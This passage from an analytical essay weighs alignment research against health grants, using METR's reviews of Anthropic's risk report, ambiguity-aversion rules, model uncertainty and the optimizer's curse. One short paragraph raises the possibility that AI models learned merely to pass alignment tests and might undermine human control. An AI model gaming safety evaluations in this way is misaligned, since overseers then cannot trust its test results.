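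METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed these claims in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not remove anything.

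METR's reviews of a different danger, AI that automates research and development, reached similar conclusions. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker Anthropic models was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Part of it was a small staff survey in which the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It relied instead on later tests and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November with much greater access to company data, again found the risk low, but this time METR thought that Anthropic's models might have crossed the company's early warning threshold by July.

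These reviews do not fully support either side of the funding dispute. METR repeatedly judged the current risk low, and the reviews do not cover the rest of the century, so supporters of inclusion can't cite them as evidence of a high risk. But supporters of exclusion can't treat safety as well established. If the low rating rests mainly on the models' limited abilities, it will become less reassuring as they improve. Under E3, weak evidence that models are safe would also get no more weight than weak evidence that they are dangerous. METR did not follow such a rule, but gave its best guess and explained how poor the evidence for it was.

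Better evidence would be hard to get at present. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may have just taught the models to do well on those tests. A funder who rejects every existing forecast could still pay for better ways to measure this, and any result would be evidence about the early steps of the mechanism.

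## Deciding when the probability itself is unclear

E3 covers ambiguous evidence as well as weak evidence, and forecasts of AI catastrophe are ambiguous because informed people's estimates range from almost zero to well over 10%. Many people are reluctant to act when they can't tell which probability is right. Economists have studied this reluctance since the 1960s and have developed several formal rules for choosing under ambiguity. If one of those rules required ignoring the forecasts, E3 would have respectable theoretical support.

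### Ellsberg's urns

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, the economist Ellsberg (1961) imagined two urns that each hold 100 red and black balls. One urn has exactly 50 of each colour. The other could have anywhere from 0 to 100 red balls. A bettor chooses which urn to draw from and wins $100 if the ball is a particular colour.

Most people did not mind which colour they bet on, but they preferred to draw from the known urn. No probability can explain this. Someone who prefers the known urn when betting on red seems to think the unknown urn has a less than 50% chance of giving red. The same person also prefers the known urn when betting on black, so they seem to think the chance of black is below 50% too. Both can't be true, because the ball must be red or black and the two chances must add up to 100%.

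These choices conflict with the statistician Leonard Savage's theory that a rational person acts as though every event had a definite probability. Ellsberg tried such examples on leading decision theorists. Some stuck to Savage's theory, but others, including Savage himself, wanted to keep their choices even after thinking about the conflict. Many people would also accept slightly worse odds to avoid the unknown urn, drawing from the known one even if only 49 of its 100 balls had the winning colour.

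Economists call a preference for known over unknown probabilities ambiguity aversion. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) describe it as ubiquitous in the real world. Experiments have generally confirmed it when people stand to gain, but in some studies of losses most people preferred the ambiguous option. A funder therefore can't assume that the public is ambiguity-averse about losses such as catastrophes.

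Ellsberg also suggested that an observer could recognise a situation as ambiguous when the information is scanty, unreliable or conflicting, when people's expectations differ widely, or when they express little confidence in their own estimates. Forecasts of AI catastrophe meet all of these conditions. He gave the results of research and development as one example of ambiguity, so the effect of a grant for alignment research is probably ambiguous too.

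### The worst case and a softer rule

A decision-maker can respond to ambiguity by using a set of probabilities instead of a single one. The set contains every probability they can't reasonably rule out. For drawing red from the unknown urn, it runs from 0% to 100%.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave the best-known rule for choosing with such a set. The decision-maker works out the expected result of an option under each probability in the set and keeps only the worst. The rule, called maxmin, is to choose the option whose worst expected result is best. In symbols, the value of an option *f* is

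V(*f*) = min E_P[*u*(*f*)], taking the minimum over every *P* in *C*,

where *C* is the set of probabilities and *u* measures how good each result is. If *u* is simply the number of dollars, the known urn is worth $50 and the unknown urn is worth $0, whichever colour wins.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy five conditions acts as if they were following this rule with some set. One condition, ambiguity aversion, is that someone who is indifferent between two options must like a mixture of them at least as much. For example, half a bet on red and half a bet on black, both on the unknown urn, together pay $50 whatever the colour. But the proof derives the set from a person's preferences, so it doesn't help a funder decide which forecasts of AI catastrophe belong in the set.

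Maxmin is extreme because it takes no account of how plausible the worst case is. Ellsberg's own rule was milder, taking a weighted average of the best estimate and the worst case, with more weight on the best estimate when the decision-maker has more confidence in it. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed another alternative in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (2005). The decision-maker gives each probability *P* in the set a weight μ(*P*) for how plausible it is, and then calculates

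V(*f*) = Σ μ(*P*) φ(E_P[*u*(*f*)]).

The function φ represents the decision-maker's attitude to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, the decision-maker averages the expected results. If it flattens as results improve, bad expected results count for more than good ones.

Suppose the unknown urn has either 20 or 80 red balls, and the two seem equally plausible. A bet on red has an expected value of $20 or $80, which averages $50. If φ is the square root, its average is (√20 + √80) / 2 = 6.71, which equals √45, so the bettor values the bet the same as a certain $45. This bettor would give up $5 of expected value to avoid the ambiguity, whereas a maxmin bettor would value the bet at $20.

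### A health programme against alignment research

An invented example illustrates what these rules imply for funding. A funder can afford one of two grants. A health programme would save 100 lives. Alignment research would reduce the probability of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people by one hundred-thousandth of whatever that probability is. If the catastrophe were certain without the research, the research would save 8,000 lives in expectation. The funder thinks the probability is between 0.01% and 3%, so the research would save between 0.8 and 240. The two grants would save the same expected number of lives at a probability of 1.25%, which is inside the funder's range.

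The maxmin rule gives different answers depending on what the funder counts. In the table, total deaths are the expected deaths from the catastrophe plus the 100 patients who die if the health programme goes unfunded.

| What the funder counts | Worst case with the health programme | Worst case with alignment research | Maxmin choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved by the grant | 100 saved | 0.8 saved | Health programme |
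| Total deaths | 24,000,000 | 23,999,860 | Alignment research |
| Total deaths, if the research might achieve nothing | 24,000,000 | 24,000,100 | Health programme |

If the funder counts lives saved by the grant, the worst case is that the probability of catastrophe was tiny, because the research then had little to prevent. If the funder counts total deaths, the worst case is a probability of 3%, which is also when the research does the most good. Alignment research is then like fire insurance, which helps the owner most if the house burns down, though it is a poor purchase if there is never a fire.

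The same reversal happens with Ellsberg's urns. A maxmin bettor who owns nothing prefers a bet on black from the known urn, worth $50, to one from the unknown urn, worth $0. But suppose the bettor already holds a bet on red from the unknown urn and will draw only one ball from it. Adding a bet on black from that urn guarantees $100, while adding one from the known urn guarantees an expected value of only $50, so the bettor now prefers the unknown urn.

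Total deaths seem the better thing to count. Gilboa and Schmeidler apply their rule to everything that results from a choice under each possible state of the world, including deaths that no grant could have prevented. Caution is also meant to protect people from bad outcomes, rather than to protect the funder from having made no difference. A funder can reasonably see its job as answering only for its own grants, but that isn't a reason to think the public is safer.

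Ellsberg noticed that his rule tends to favour carrying on as before, because people think they know the risks of a familiar activity better than those of a new one. He added that this confidence may be self-deceptive if they are "ignoring some treacherous possibilities". If AI might cause a catastrophe, continuing without alignment research also has ambiguous consequences, though a health funder that has never supported such research may regard the risks of continuing as known.

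The last row of the table helps supporters of exclusion more. The benefit of alignment research is unproven, so a careful funder should allow for the possibility that the research achieves nothing. A maxmin funder who does so will choose the health programme however likely the catastrophe is. Even if the catastrophe were certain and the research would probably save 8,000 lives, the worst case of funding the research would still be 100 extra deaths.

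But this argument excludes almost all research, because almost any project might achieve nothing, including one on cancer or malaria. A strict maxmin funder would never pay for such a project while it could buy a treatment with a known benefit. A science agency that rejects this conclusion for cancer can't use the same reasoning to exclude AI.

The smooth rule avoids such extreme results, but it can favour either side. Suppose the only two plausible probabilities are 0.01% and 3%, and the research works as described. A funder who is neutral about ambiguity chooses the research if 3% gets at least 41% of the weight. If φ is the square root of lives saved by the grant, that threshold rises to 62%, so ambiguity aversion makes the research harder to fund. Now suppose φ applies to total deaths, and is curved so that one more expected death counts twice as much when the total is 24 million as when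 it is 80,000. The threshold then falls to 26%.

Ambiguity aversion therefore doesn't favour either grant until the funder specifies what is ambiguous and what they are counting. It also gives E3 little support, because a funder who follows one of these rules still has to use the range of probabilities, even if only one end of it affects the decision. Maxmin comes closest to E3 when the funder counts lives saved by the grant and includes zero in the range, since the research is then worth nothing in the worst case. But poor evidence alone doesn't justify including zero.

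### The dispute over whether ambiguity aversion is rational

Economists also disagree about whether people should be ambiguity-averse. Savage's theory includes the sure-thing principle: if two options give the same result when some event happens, that result should not affect the choice between them. Ellsberg tested this with an urn of 90 balls, 30 of them red and the other 60 black or yellow in an unknown mix. Most people would rather bet on red, which has a known chance of one in three, than on black. Most would also rather bet on "black or yellow", which has a known chance of two in three, than on "red or yellow". Together, these preferences violate the principle, because adding yellow as a winning color changes the bets on red and black in the same way and so should not reverse the choice between them.

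Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argue that such choices seem reasonable only when people make them once. They consider a choice rational if people would stand by it after hearing what it implies. They think ambiguity-averse people would be embarrassed by some of what they would have to do when new information arrives between decisions.

A maxmin bettor may refuse free information. Suppose the bettor plans to bet on "black or yellow", and someone offers to reveal whether the ball is yellow before the bet becomes final. If it is yellow, the bettor wins anyway. If it isn't, the chance of red is now between one-third and 1, and the chance of black is between zero and two-thirds. The bettor switches to red because its worst case is better. Hearing the information therefore replaces a known two-thirds chance of winning with one that might be as low as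 one-third. A bettor who foresees the switch would pay up to about $33 not to be told.

A bettor who does not foresee the switch can lose money without gaining anything. They might pay a small fee to keep the bet on "black or yellow" open, then switch to red after learning that the ball isn't yellow. They would end up with "red or yellow", a bet they could have had without paying the fee.

Bettors can avoid both problems by sticking to their original plans, but then sunk costs affect their choices. Suppose that yellow wins only for those who paid extra beforehand. Once the bettors learn that the ball isn't yellow, the payment is lost and they all face the same choice between red and black. Yet those who stick to their plans will bet on black if they paid and on red if they didn't.

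Refusing information would be the most awkward of these problems for a research funder, which exists to produce it. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that refusing it can reflect an ordinary trade-off. In the urn example, the bettor gives up some knowledge to keep a bet with known odds. Al-Najjar and Weinstein had considered a similar defence. They accept that people may sensibly limit their own options to influence an opponent or resist a craving for cigarettes. But they think ambiguity-averse bettors are guarding against their own future reasoning, which rational people would change instead.

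Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, takes a position between the two. He agrees that theories of ambiguity aversion have failed to show that Ellsberg's choices are rational. But he thinks a rational person facing ambiguity should look for a robust option instead of simply avoiding ambiguity. He also argues that robust choices properly depend on context, even though this violates the usual consistency requirements.

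Savage's rule of minimax regret, proposed in 1951, is one way to look for a robust option. For each grant, the funder works out how many more lives the other could have saved at most, then chooses the grant with the smaller figure. In the example, the health programme could save up to 140 fewer lives than the research, if the probability is 3%. The research could save up to 100 fewer than the health programme, if it achieves nothing. The funder would therefore choose the research, whether it counts lives saved or total deaths. If the grants can be any size and their benefits grow in proportion, the funder can reduce the largest possible loss to about 58 lives by splitting the money, with about 58% going to research.

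This answer still depends on the ends of the range. If the highest plausible probability were 2%, the health programme would rank first in a choice between whole grants. The ranking can also change when a third grant becomes available, which is the kind of dependence on context that Nehring defends. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) surveys several other alternatives to the single-probability approach, but none has gained general acceptance. A funder can reasonably use one of these rules to check a decision, but E3 requires a rule that rational people would have to accept and that gives ambiguous forecasts no weight.

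### Reasons that apply to a public body

A public funder may have reasons for caution that a bettor lacks. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people avoid the unknown urn out of habit, because in ordinary life someone else may have fixed the odds. The habit is a mistake in an experiment where nobody can do that. But a funder often deals with people who want its money. If it accepted any probability within a wide range, applicants could gain by arguing for whichever end helped them. Discounting poorly supported probabilities, including low estimates from AI companies, reduces the reward for overstating or understating the risk.

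A public funder also spends taxpayers' money. Individuals can act on the probability they believe, but taxpayers disagree about it, and officials have no obvious right to choose among their estimates. A set of probabilities represents this disagreement better than a single number. But the disagreement doesn't justify acting on one end of the set, because a policy based on either 0.01% or 3% could draw complaints from citizens who believe the other figure.

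Other differences between agencies and individuals count against ambiguity aversion. An agency makes thousands of grants, so it can tolerate many failures, while a bettor in Ellsberg's experiment may draw only once. Making many grants helps less with AI, because if the danger is negligible, every alignment grant will have been wasted for the same reason. An agency also has a duty to treat similar cases alike. If it behaved like the bettor who paid extra for yellow, it could fund one proposal and reject an identical one because of money it had already spent and could not recover.

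### Reporting confidence separately

*Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2015), by the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser, offers a way to take ambiguity seriously without building it into the choice. It discusses the advice President Obama received before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden. Officials' estimates of the chance that bin Laden was in the compound ranged from 30% or 40% to 95%, and Obama found the discussion confusing. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that advisers can always condense such a range into a single probability and should report their confidence separately. In their view, a statement of confidence is most useful when it indicates how far new information might change that probability.

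In the grant example, equal weights on 0.01% and 3% give a probability of about 1.5%, and the research saves 120 lives in expectation. A funder who has to decide today and wants to save the most lives in expectation should choose the research. The width of the range doesn't affect that decision, but it would matter if the funder could wait. If a free study would reveal which of the two probabilities was right, the funder could choose the research at 3% and the health programme at 0.01%, saving (240 + 100) / 2 = 170 lives on average. The study would be worth about 50 lives, minus any lives lost to the delay. If it could only move the estimate to 1.4% or 1.6%, it would be worth nothing for this decision, because the research would save more lives in expectation either way.

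Supporters of maxmin can object that equal weights have no better basis than any others. The objection is serious here because the funder's choice changes if the weight on 3% falls from 50% to 40%. The best reply is the reasoning behind I3, that any choice favours some weights even if nobody states them. Stating them at least lets others challenge them, but it doesn't make them more accurate. A funder whose decision depends on such a small change should say so.

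In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018), Friedman and Zeckhauser divide confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions vary, and how much new information could change the estimate. A single label such as "low confidence" does not distinguish between these parts, but in their experiment each one affected national security professionals' judgements differently.

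A funder who followed this advice would report all three alongside its probability of AI catastrophe. For example, it might give a probability of 4% by 2100, which follows from LEAP's medians if slow progress is three times as likely as rapid progress. It would add that the evidence is poor, that informed opinion varies widely, and that the estimate should move towards 2% or 10% as the pace of AI progress becomes clear but will probably not change much for other reasons by 2030. The funder might then pay for better evidence first, or make a small grant that it could expand or stop later. Under E3, the same low confidence would lead it to treat the 4% as zero.

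## The chance that the model behind an estimate is wrong

Premise I2 counts a possible harm in proportion to its probability. But a published probability usually comes from an argument or a model, and either may be wrong. This possibility, called model uncertainty, sometimes matters more than the published number. A funder applying I2 therefore has to work out what probability remains after allowing for possible mistakes in the forecast.

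### Small risks and flawed arguments

A risk report gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is sound, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable*. Let X be the disaster and let A mean that the argument is sound. The overall probability is then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

The first term is the report's figure multiplied by the chance that its argument is sound. The second is the chance that the argument is flawed multiplied by the probability of disaster if it is.

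Suppose a report estimates the probability of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the possibility of a flaw adds one in a million to the probability of disaster. The overall probability is then about 1,000 times the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

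A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. A flaw can be in the theory, the model or the calculations. Lord Kelvin greatly underestimated the age of the Earth because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The designers of a 1954 nuclear test left an important reaction out of their model, and the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

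Ord and colleagues apply the formula to particle colliders. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States might produce "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists answered that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time and have not destroyed the stars. One influential analysis, which took about 30 steps, put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

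Five years after the collider began running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the argument that it was safe. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be alive to observe the Earth's destruction. Correcting the flaw did not reveal a real danger, since their new estimate of the risk was even lower, at under one in a trillion per year. But that estimate also depended on a complex model that could be wrong.

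The worry about the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva was that it might create a black hole. Physicists published no probability for this, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis, spoke of less than 10⁻⁴⁰. With a number that small, practically all the risk comes from the chance that the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues calculated that if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, with 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of disaster could be at most about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it would be overly bold to assume so low a figure without further argument.

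This seems too strict, since most mistakes in a proof that a machine is safe would not make the machine dangerous. But nobody knows the right figure, and the answer depends almost entirely on it.

Supporting an estimate with several independent arguments can reduce this risk. The Geneva analysis gave three in sequence, where the second mattered only if the first failed, and the third only if both did. If each had an independent 1% chance of failing, all three would fail one time in a million. Forecasters of AI catastrophe rarely have this advantage, because many have read the same arguments and can be wrong for the same reason.

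### Doubting a large estimate

The same formula has a much smaller effect on a large estimate. Suppose a funder sees a 3% forecast of AI catastrophe and gives the model behind it a 50% chance of being sound. If the model is unsound, the funder would put the probability at 0.1%, close to what the sceptics in the 2023 study gave for existential catastrophe. The result is 0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 0.1% = 1.55%. The table compares this with other cases, all with invented inputs.

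| Estimate if the argument is sound | Chance that it is sound | Probability if it is not | Overall probability | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 99.9% | 0.1% | about 1 in a million | 1,000 times higher |
| 1 in a million | 95% | 1% | about 0.05% | 500 times higher |
| 3% | 50% | 0.1% | 1.55% | about half |
| 3% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.39% | about an eighth |

Doubt about the model can raise a tiny estimate by orders of magnitude, but halving one's trust in a large estimate only about halves it. To lower the estimate from 3% to 0.2%, the funder would have to give the model only about a 3% chance of being sound. The second row shows why confident sceptics should raise their estimates. Suppose a sceptic has a good argument that the risk is one in a million, but admits a 5% chance that the argument is wrong, in which case they would put the risk at 1%. They should then put the overall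 risk near 0.05%. It is even harder to defend treating the probability as zero with such an argument, as E3 does in practice.

The formula was designed for calculations that don't account for the chance that they are wrong, but a forecast may already account for it. LEAP asked its panellists for an overall judgement, so a careful panellist who said 3% may have allowed for being wrong. A funder who halves that number may be counting the same doubt twice. It makes more sense to discount for problems the forecaster probably didn't consider, such as worried people being more likely to take part in these surveys.

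The funder also needs a separate reason for the 0.1%, because distrust of a forecast doesn't by itself justify a lower probability. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that past events are no guide to the odds of extinction from AI. If they are right, past events don't show that the odds are low either. A funder who would say 10% if the model were wrong should raise the 3% to 6.5%.

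### Karnofsky's adjustment

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave a general reason of this kind in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). Most people would trust an older restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars more than a new one with three reviews averaging 5. The website BeerAdvocate accounted for this by, in effect, giving every beer ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66. A beer with a single five-star review then scored 3.78, and one with 100 five-star reviews scored 4.88.

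Karnofsky wanted donors to do something similar with estimates of how much good a donation does. They should start from a prior, which is what they would expect before seeing the estimate. If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the adjusted value is

(*x*/*e*² + *m*/*s*²) / (1/*e*² + 1/*s*²),

where *x* is the estimate, *e* is the standard deviation of its error, *m* is the prior mean and *s* is the prior's standard deviation. Each number gets a weight that falls with the square of its uncertainty. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for GiveWell.

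If a typical grant is worth 1 unit, and the prior has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, an estimate of 10 with an error of 1 becomes (10 + 1) / 2 = 5.5. An estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 becomes about 1.001, barely above the prior mean. With this prior, an estimate whose error is as large as the estimate itself can never raise the value above about 1.21. An estimate of about 2.4 produces that maximum, and larger estimates have less effect.

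Karnofsky used his formula to answer a puzzle called Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands $10 and threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people if refused. Someone who multiplies the harm by even a tiny probability seems obliged to pay. Under the formula, a claim that large with no evidence has such a large error that it should barely change the decision. He thought that multiplying a bold estimate by 10% or 1% to be safe does not discount it nearly enough. In the comments on the post, he said that *Probing the Improbable* made the same mistake.

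Ord replied there that he agreed with adjusting estimates towards a prior, but thought the prior in such cases should not be normal. Under a normal prior with a mean and standard deviation of 1, a grant worth 1,000 is 999 standard deviations from the mean. The funder has practically ruled out that value in advance, so even quite good evidence for it makes no difference. Under a fat-tailed prior, extreme values become rarer much more slowly.

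As a crude stand-in for a fat-tailed prior, suppose 999 grants in 1,000 are worth 1 and the other is worth 1,000, which makes the average about 2. The estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 then shrinks to about 2.6, compared with 1.001 under the normal prior. If the error is only 250, the estimate shrinks to about 750, compared with 1.02 under the normal prior. The fat-tailed prior lets a funder recognise a rare success when the evidence is reasonably good, but still heavily discounts an estimate that is little better than a guess.

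The choice of prior can easily change which option ranks first. In the earlier example, a health programme saves 100 lives and alignment research saves an expected 120. Suppose the research estimate has a standard error of 120. If the funder thinks grants of this size save 100 lives on average, with a standard deviation of 100, the adjusted estimate for the research is 108 and it still ranks first. If the funder instead bases the prior on speculative research, which saves 20 lives on average with a standard deviation of 20, the adjusted estimate is 23 and the health programme ranks first. Karnofsky acknowledged that people can dispute which comparison is right. He preferred to state his intuition openly rather than rely on a formula that leaves out most of what he knows. A private adviser can do this more easily than a public agency.

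*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) correctly says that the probabilities claimed for an AI disaster are far from tiny, and rejects the comparison with Pascal's mugging for that reason. But a funder pays for a reduction in risk, and in the example the research lowers the probability of catastrophe by at most 3 in 10 million. That figure depends on a guess about how much the research achieves, and nobody has surveyed hundreds of experts on that question. Karnofsky's adjustment therefore weakens claims about what a grant will do more than it weakens forecasts of the catastrophe.

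Karnofsky's criticism is also a weaker objection to I2 than it first appears because, as several readers noticed, it was aimed at a way of estimating expected value, not at the goal of maximising it. Amodei thought the disagreement was more practical, saying that "Expected value as a goal is fine" but that people who write down explicit probabilities and payoffs often do worse than people who use rules of thumb. On that view, a funder could accept I2 and still refuse to rank AI against asthma by multiplying probabilities by payoffs.

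### The optimizer's curse

Estimates can mislead a funder even if they are right on average, because the funder picks the projects with the highest estimates, and those are more likely to be too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. If three projects are all worth zero and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be 0.85 on average, so a funder who chooses that project should expect it to fall short of its estimate by 0.85. With 100 such projects, the expected shortfall rises to about 2.5.

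The usual remedy, like Karnofsky's, is to pull every estimate towards a prior before ranking them. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post by a statistician, mentions a 2007 paper that, like Smith and Winkler's, used hierarchical Bayesian methods. These methods use the whole set of estimates to work out how much the options really differ, which helps determine how far to pull each estimate. The remedy needs a reasonable set of comparable options, and it is not obvious what those are for AI catastrophe. Avoiding formulas does not solve the problem. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) observes that informal comparisons between funding opportunities also combine uncertainty, possible bias and a search for the best option.

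The curse is weaker when the options' true values are far apart, because errors then seldom change which option ranks first. Smith and Winkler illustrated this with a simulation, but later found a calculation error in it of the kind that worried Ord and colleagues. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction replaced the numbers but kept the conclusion.

A funder who looks through dozens of speculative dangers and picks the one with the largest expected toll will probably pick an overestimated one. Advocates may already have done some of this selection by publicising the most alarming dangers. But a health programme chosen from hundreds of proposals has also been selected for a high estimate, so a fair comparison has to correct both estimates.

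### When the worst case dominates

I2 can also fail when the worst outcomes are bad enough relative to how rare they are. If each possible disaster in a series is ten times worse and 100 times rarer than the one before, they add 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on to the expected loss, for a total of about 1.11. Leaving out the most extreme ones hardly matters. If each is ten times worse but only five times rarer, they add 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the total grows without limit.

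The economist Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that climate change may be like the second series. As a very rough guess, he gave a 5% chance that the world would eventually warm by more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. His main argument, which was mathematical, was that scientists have to infer how widely outcomes can vary from limited observations. Even if the outcomes follow a thin-tailed distribution such as the bell curve, not knowing its width gives the predictions a fat tail.

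Weitzman combined this with a standard assumption in economics, that an extra dollar matters more to people the poorer they are. In his model, as people get poorer, the value of that dollar rises faster than the probability of being that poor falls. Society would therefore pay an unlimited price today for one more guaranteed unit of consumption in the future, a result he called the dismal theorem.

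Setting a maximum loss, as Weitzman himself did, makes the expected loss finite, but its size then depends on the maximum. In the series above, the expected loss is 127 if the worst disaster is a million times worse than the first, and 511 if it is 100 million times worse. Weitzman thought economists had no good way to choose the maximum.

Nordhaus (2010) replied in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* that the theorem needs two strong assumptions, that the tail is fat enough and that the loss becomes infinitely bad as consumption approaches zero. Under the second assumption, society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 10⁻¹,⁰⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰. Nordhaus also found that the tails in two databases of past economic disasters did not seem fat enough. Extreme outcomes affect a decision only if the decision can change them, so if no policy could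 stop the very worst asteroids, they would be irrelevant to the choice of policy. In the published version, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), Nordhaus concludes that there is no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies.

In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, Millner (2013) sorted the criticisms of the theorem and found that many could be answered. For example, physics may limit how much the world can warm by a given date, but the theorem still holds if some possible temperature would reduce consumption to zero. The remaining criticism was about the value placed on extreme losses, because other reasonable ways of valuing them give finite answers even with fat tails. Millner concluded that the dispute is largely about how bad a society should consider a catastrophe to be, which more climate data would not settle.

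A funder who counts only people alive today, as Shulman and Thornley do, already limits the possible loss to about 8 billion deaths, so the dismal theorem does not apply. The worst case still has a large influence on the estimate. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction by 2100, which is 240 million expected deaths, and a 12% chance of catastrophe. If the other 9 percentage points are disasters that kill exactly a tenth of humanity, they add only 72 million, and extinction accounts for more than three-quarters of the expected deaths despite being less likely. Ord and colleagues suggest that the loss of all future generations may be an even greater harm than the deaths themselves. A funder who counted that loss would face a problem close to Weitzman's, because the total would depend on a guess about how many people might ever live.

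### Which average to use

A funder with several models can combine them by multiplying each model's probability by the chance that the model is right, then adding the results. This extends the formula of Ord and colleagues, which covers two cases, to any number of models. The result is a weighted arithmetic average, and another kind of average can give a very different answer.

Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk for *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, 14 of whom called themselves experts. The survey asked about six steps that would all have to happen for an out-of-control AI to permanently disempower humanity, assuming someone builds artificial general intelligence. This outcome differs from an AI catastrophe as defined earlier. The steps included whether safe systems would be harder to build than unsafe ones and whether people would fail to contain an AI that sought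 power. Multiplying the group's average answers gave an 18.7% chance that all six steps would happen.

Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. In each one, a computer picked one respondent's answer to each question at random and multiplied the six. Bates summarised the results with a geometric mean of the odds. To calculate this, one turns each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies all *n* of the odds together, takes the *n*th root and turns the result back into a probability. The answer was about 1.6%. The arithmetic mean of the same simulations was about 9.7%. (The 18.7% was higher because the average answers to each question were also geometric means of odds, and people who were nearly certain pulled them up.)

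A funder should use the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, as the earlier choice between two grants shows. The alignment research would save an expected 0.8 lives if the probability is 0.01% and 240 if it is 3%. The two are equally likely, so the expected number of lives saved is 120, which is what the arithmetic mean gives. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of about 0.18%, which gives only 14 lives and would wrongly lead the funder to choose the health programme.

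Bates's results have the same problem. About 5% of the simulations had a risk of 50% or more. Those simulations alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability, so it is higher than 1.6%.

A geometric mean can be a sensible way to pool the opinions of several people who have similar information, and it is sometimes a better guide than the arithmetic mean to what the group knows. But each of Bates's simulations is a combination of answers from up to six people, not an opinion, and possibly nobody believes the combination. The method also assumes that people's answers to different questions are unrelated, although someone who is pessimistic about one step may well be pessimistic about the others.

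A funder could pool opinions about each step geometrically and still base its decision on the arithmetic mean of the final probabilities. Neither average corrects a mistake in the list of steps. In Bates's model, disaster requires six things to go wrong in sequence, and a model with several separate routes to disaster would probably give a higher probability.

Bates put less weight on the 1.6% than on the spread of results. About half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, while a few gave a very high one. Bates therefore recommended that funders spend more on finding out whether we live in a low-risk or a high-risk world. That advice does not depend on the choice of average.

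### Whether burden estimates need the same corrections

Burden estimates can be wrong for all of these reasons too. For example, the twentyfold rise in the estimated toll from four metals in food came mainly from a change of model. A low burden estimate is especially unreliable as a forecast. Using the 2018 burden of COVID-19, which was zero, as a forecast would have meant assuming that no new disease would appear. The formula of Ord and colleagues would have given a higher figure.

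Karnofsky's adjustment can also change a burden figure considerably. WHO's unadjusted estimate is that lead in food causes 466,000 deaths, with an interval that implies a standard error of roughly 314,000. If a funder expected a contaminant of this kind to cause 100,000 deaths, with a standard deviation of 100,000 (both numbers are invented), the adjusted estimate would be about 134,000. GiveWell was arguing mainly about global health estimates, including a claim that deworming could prevent the loss of a DALY for $3.40. It suspected that errors explained much of the difference between such estimates.

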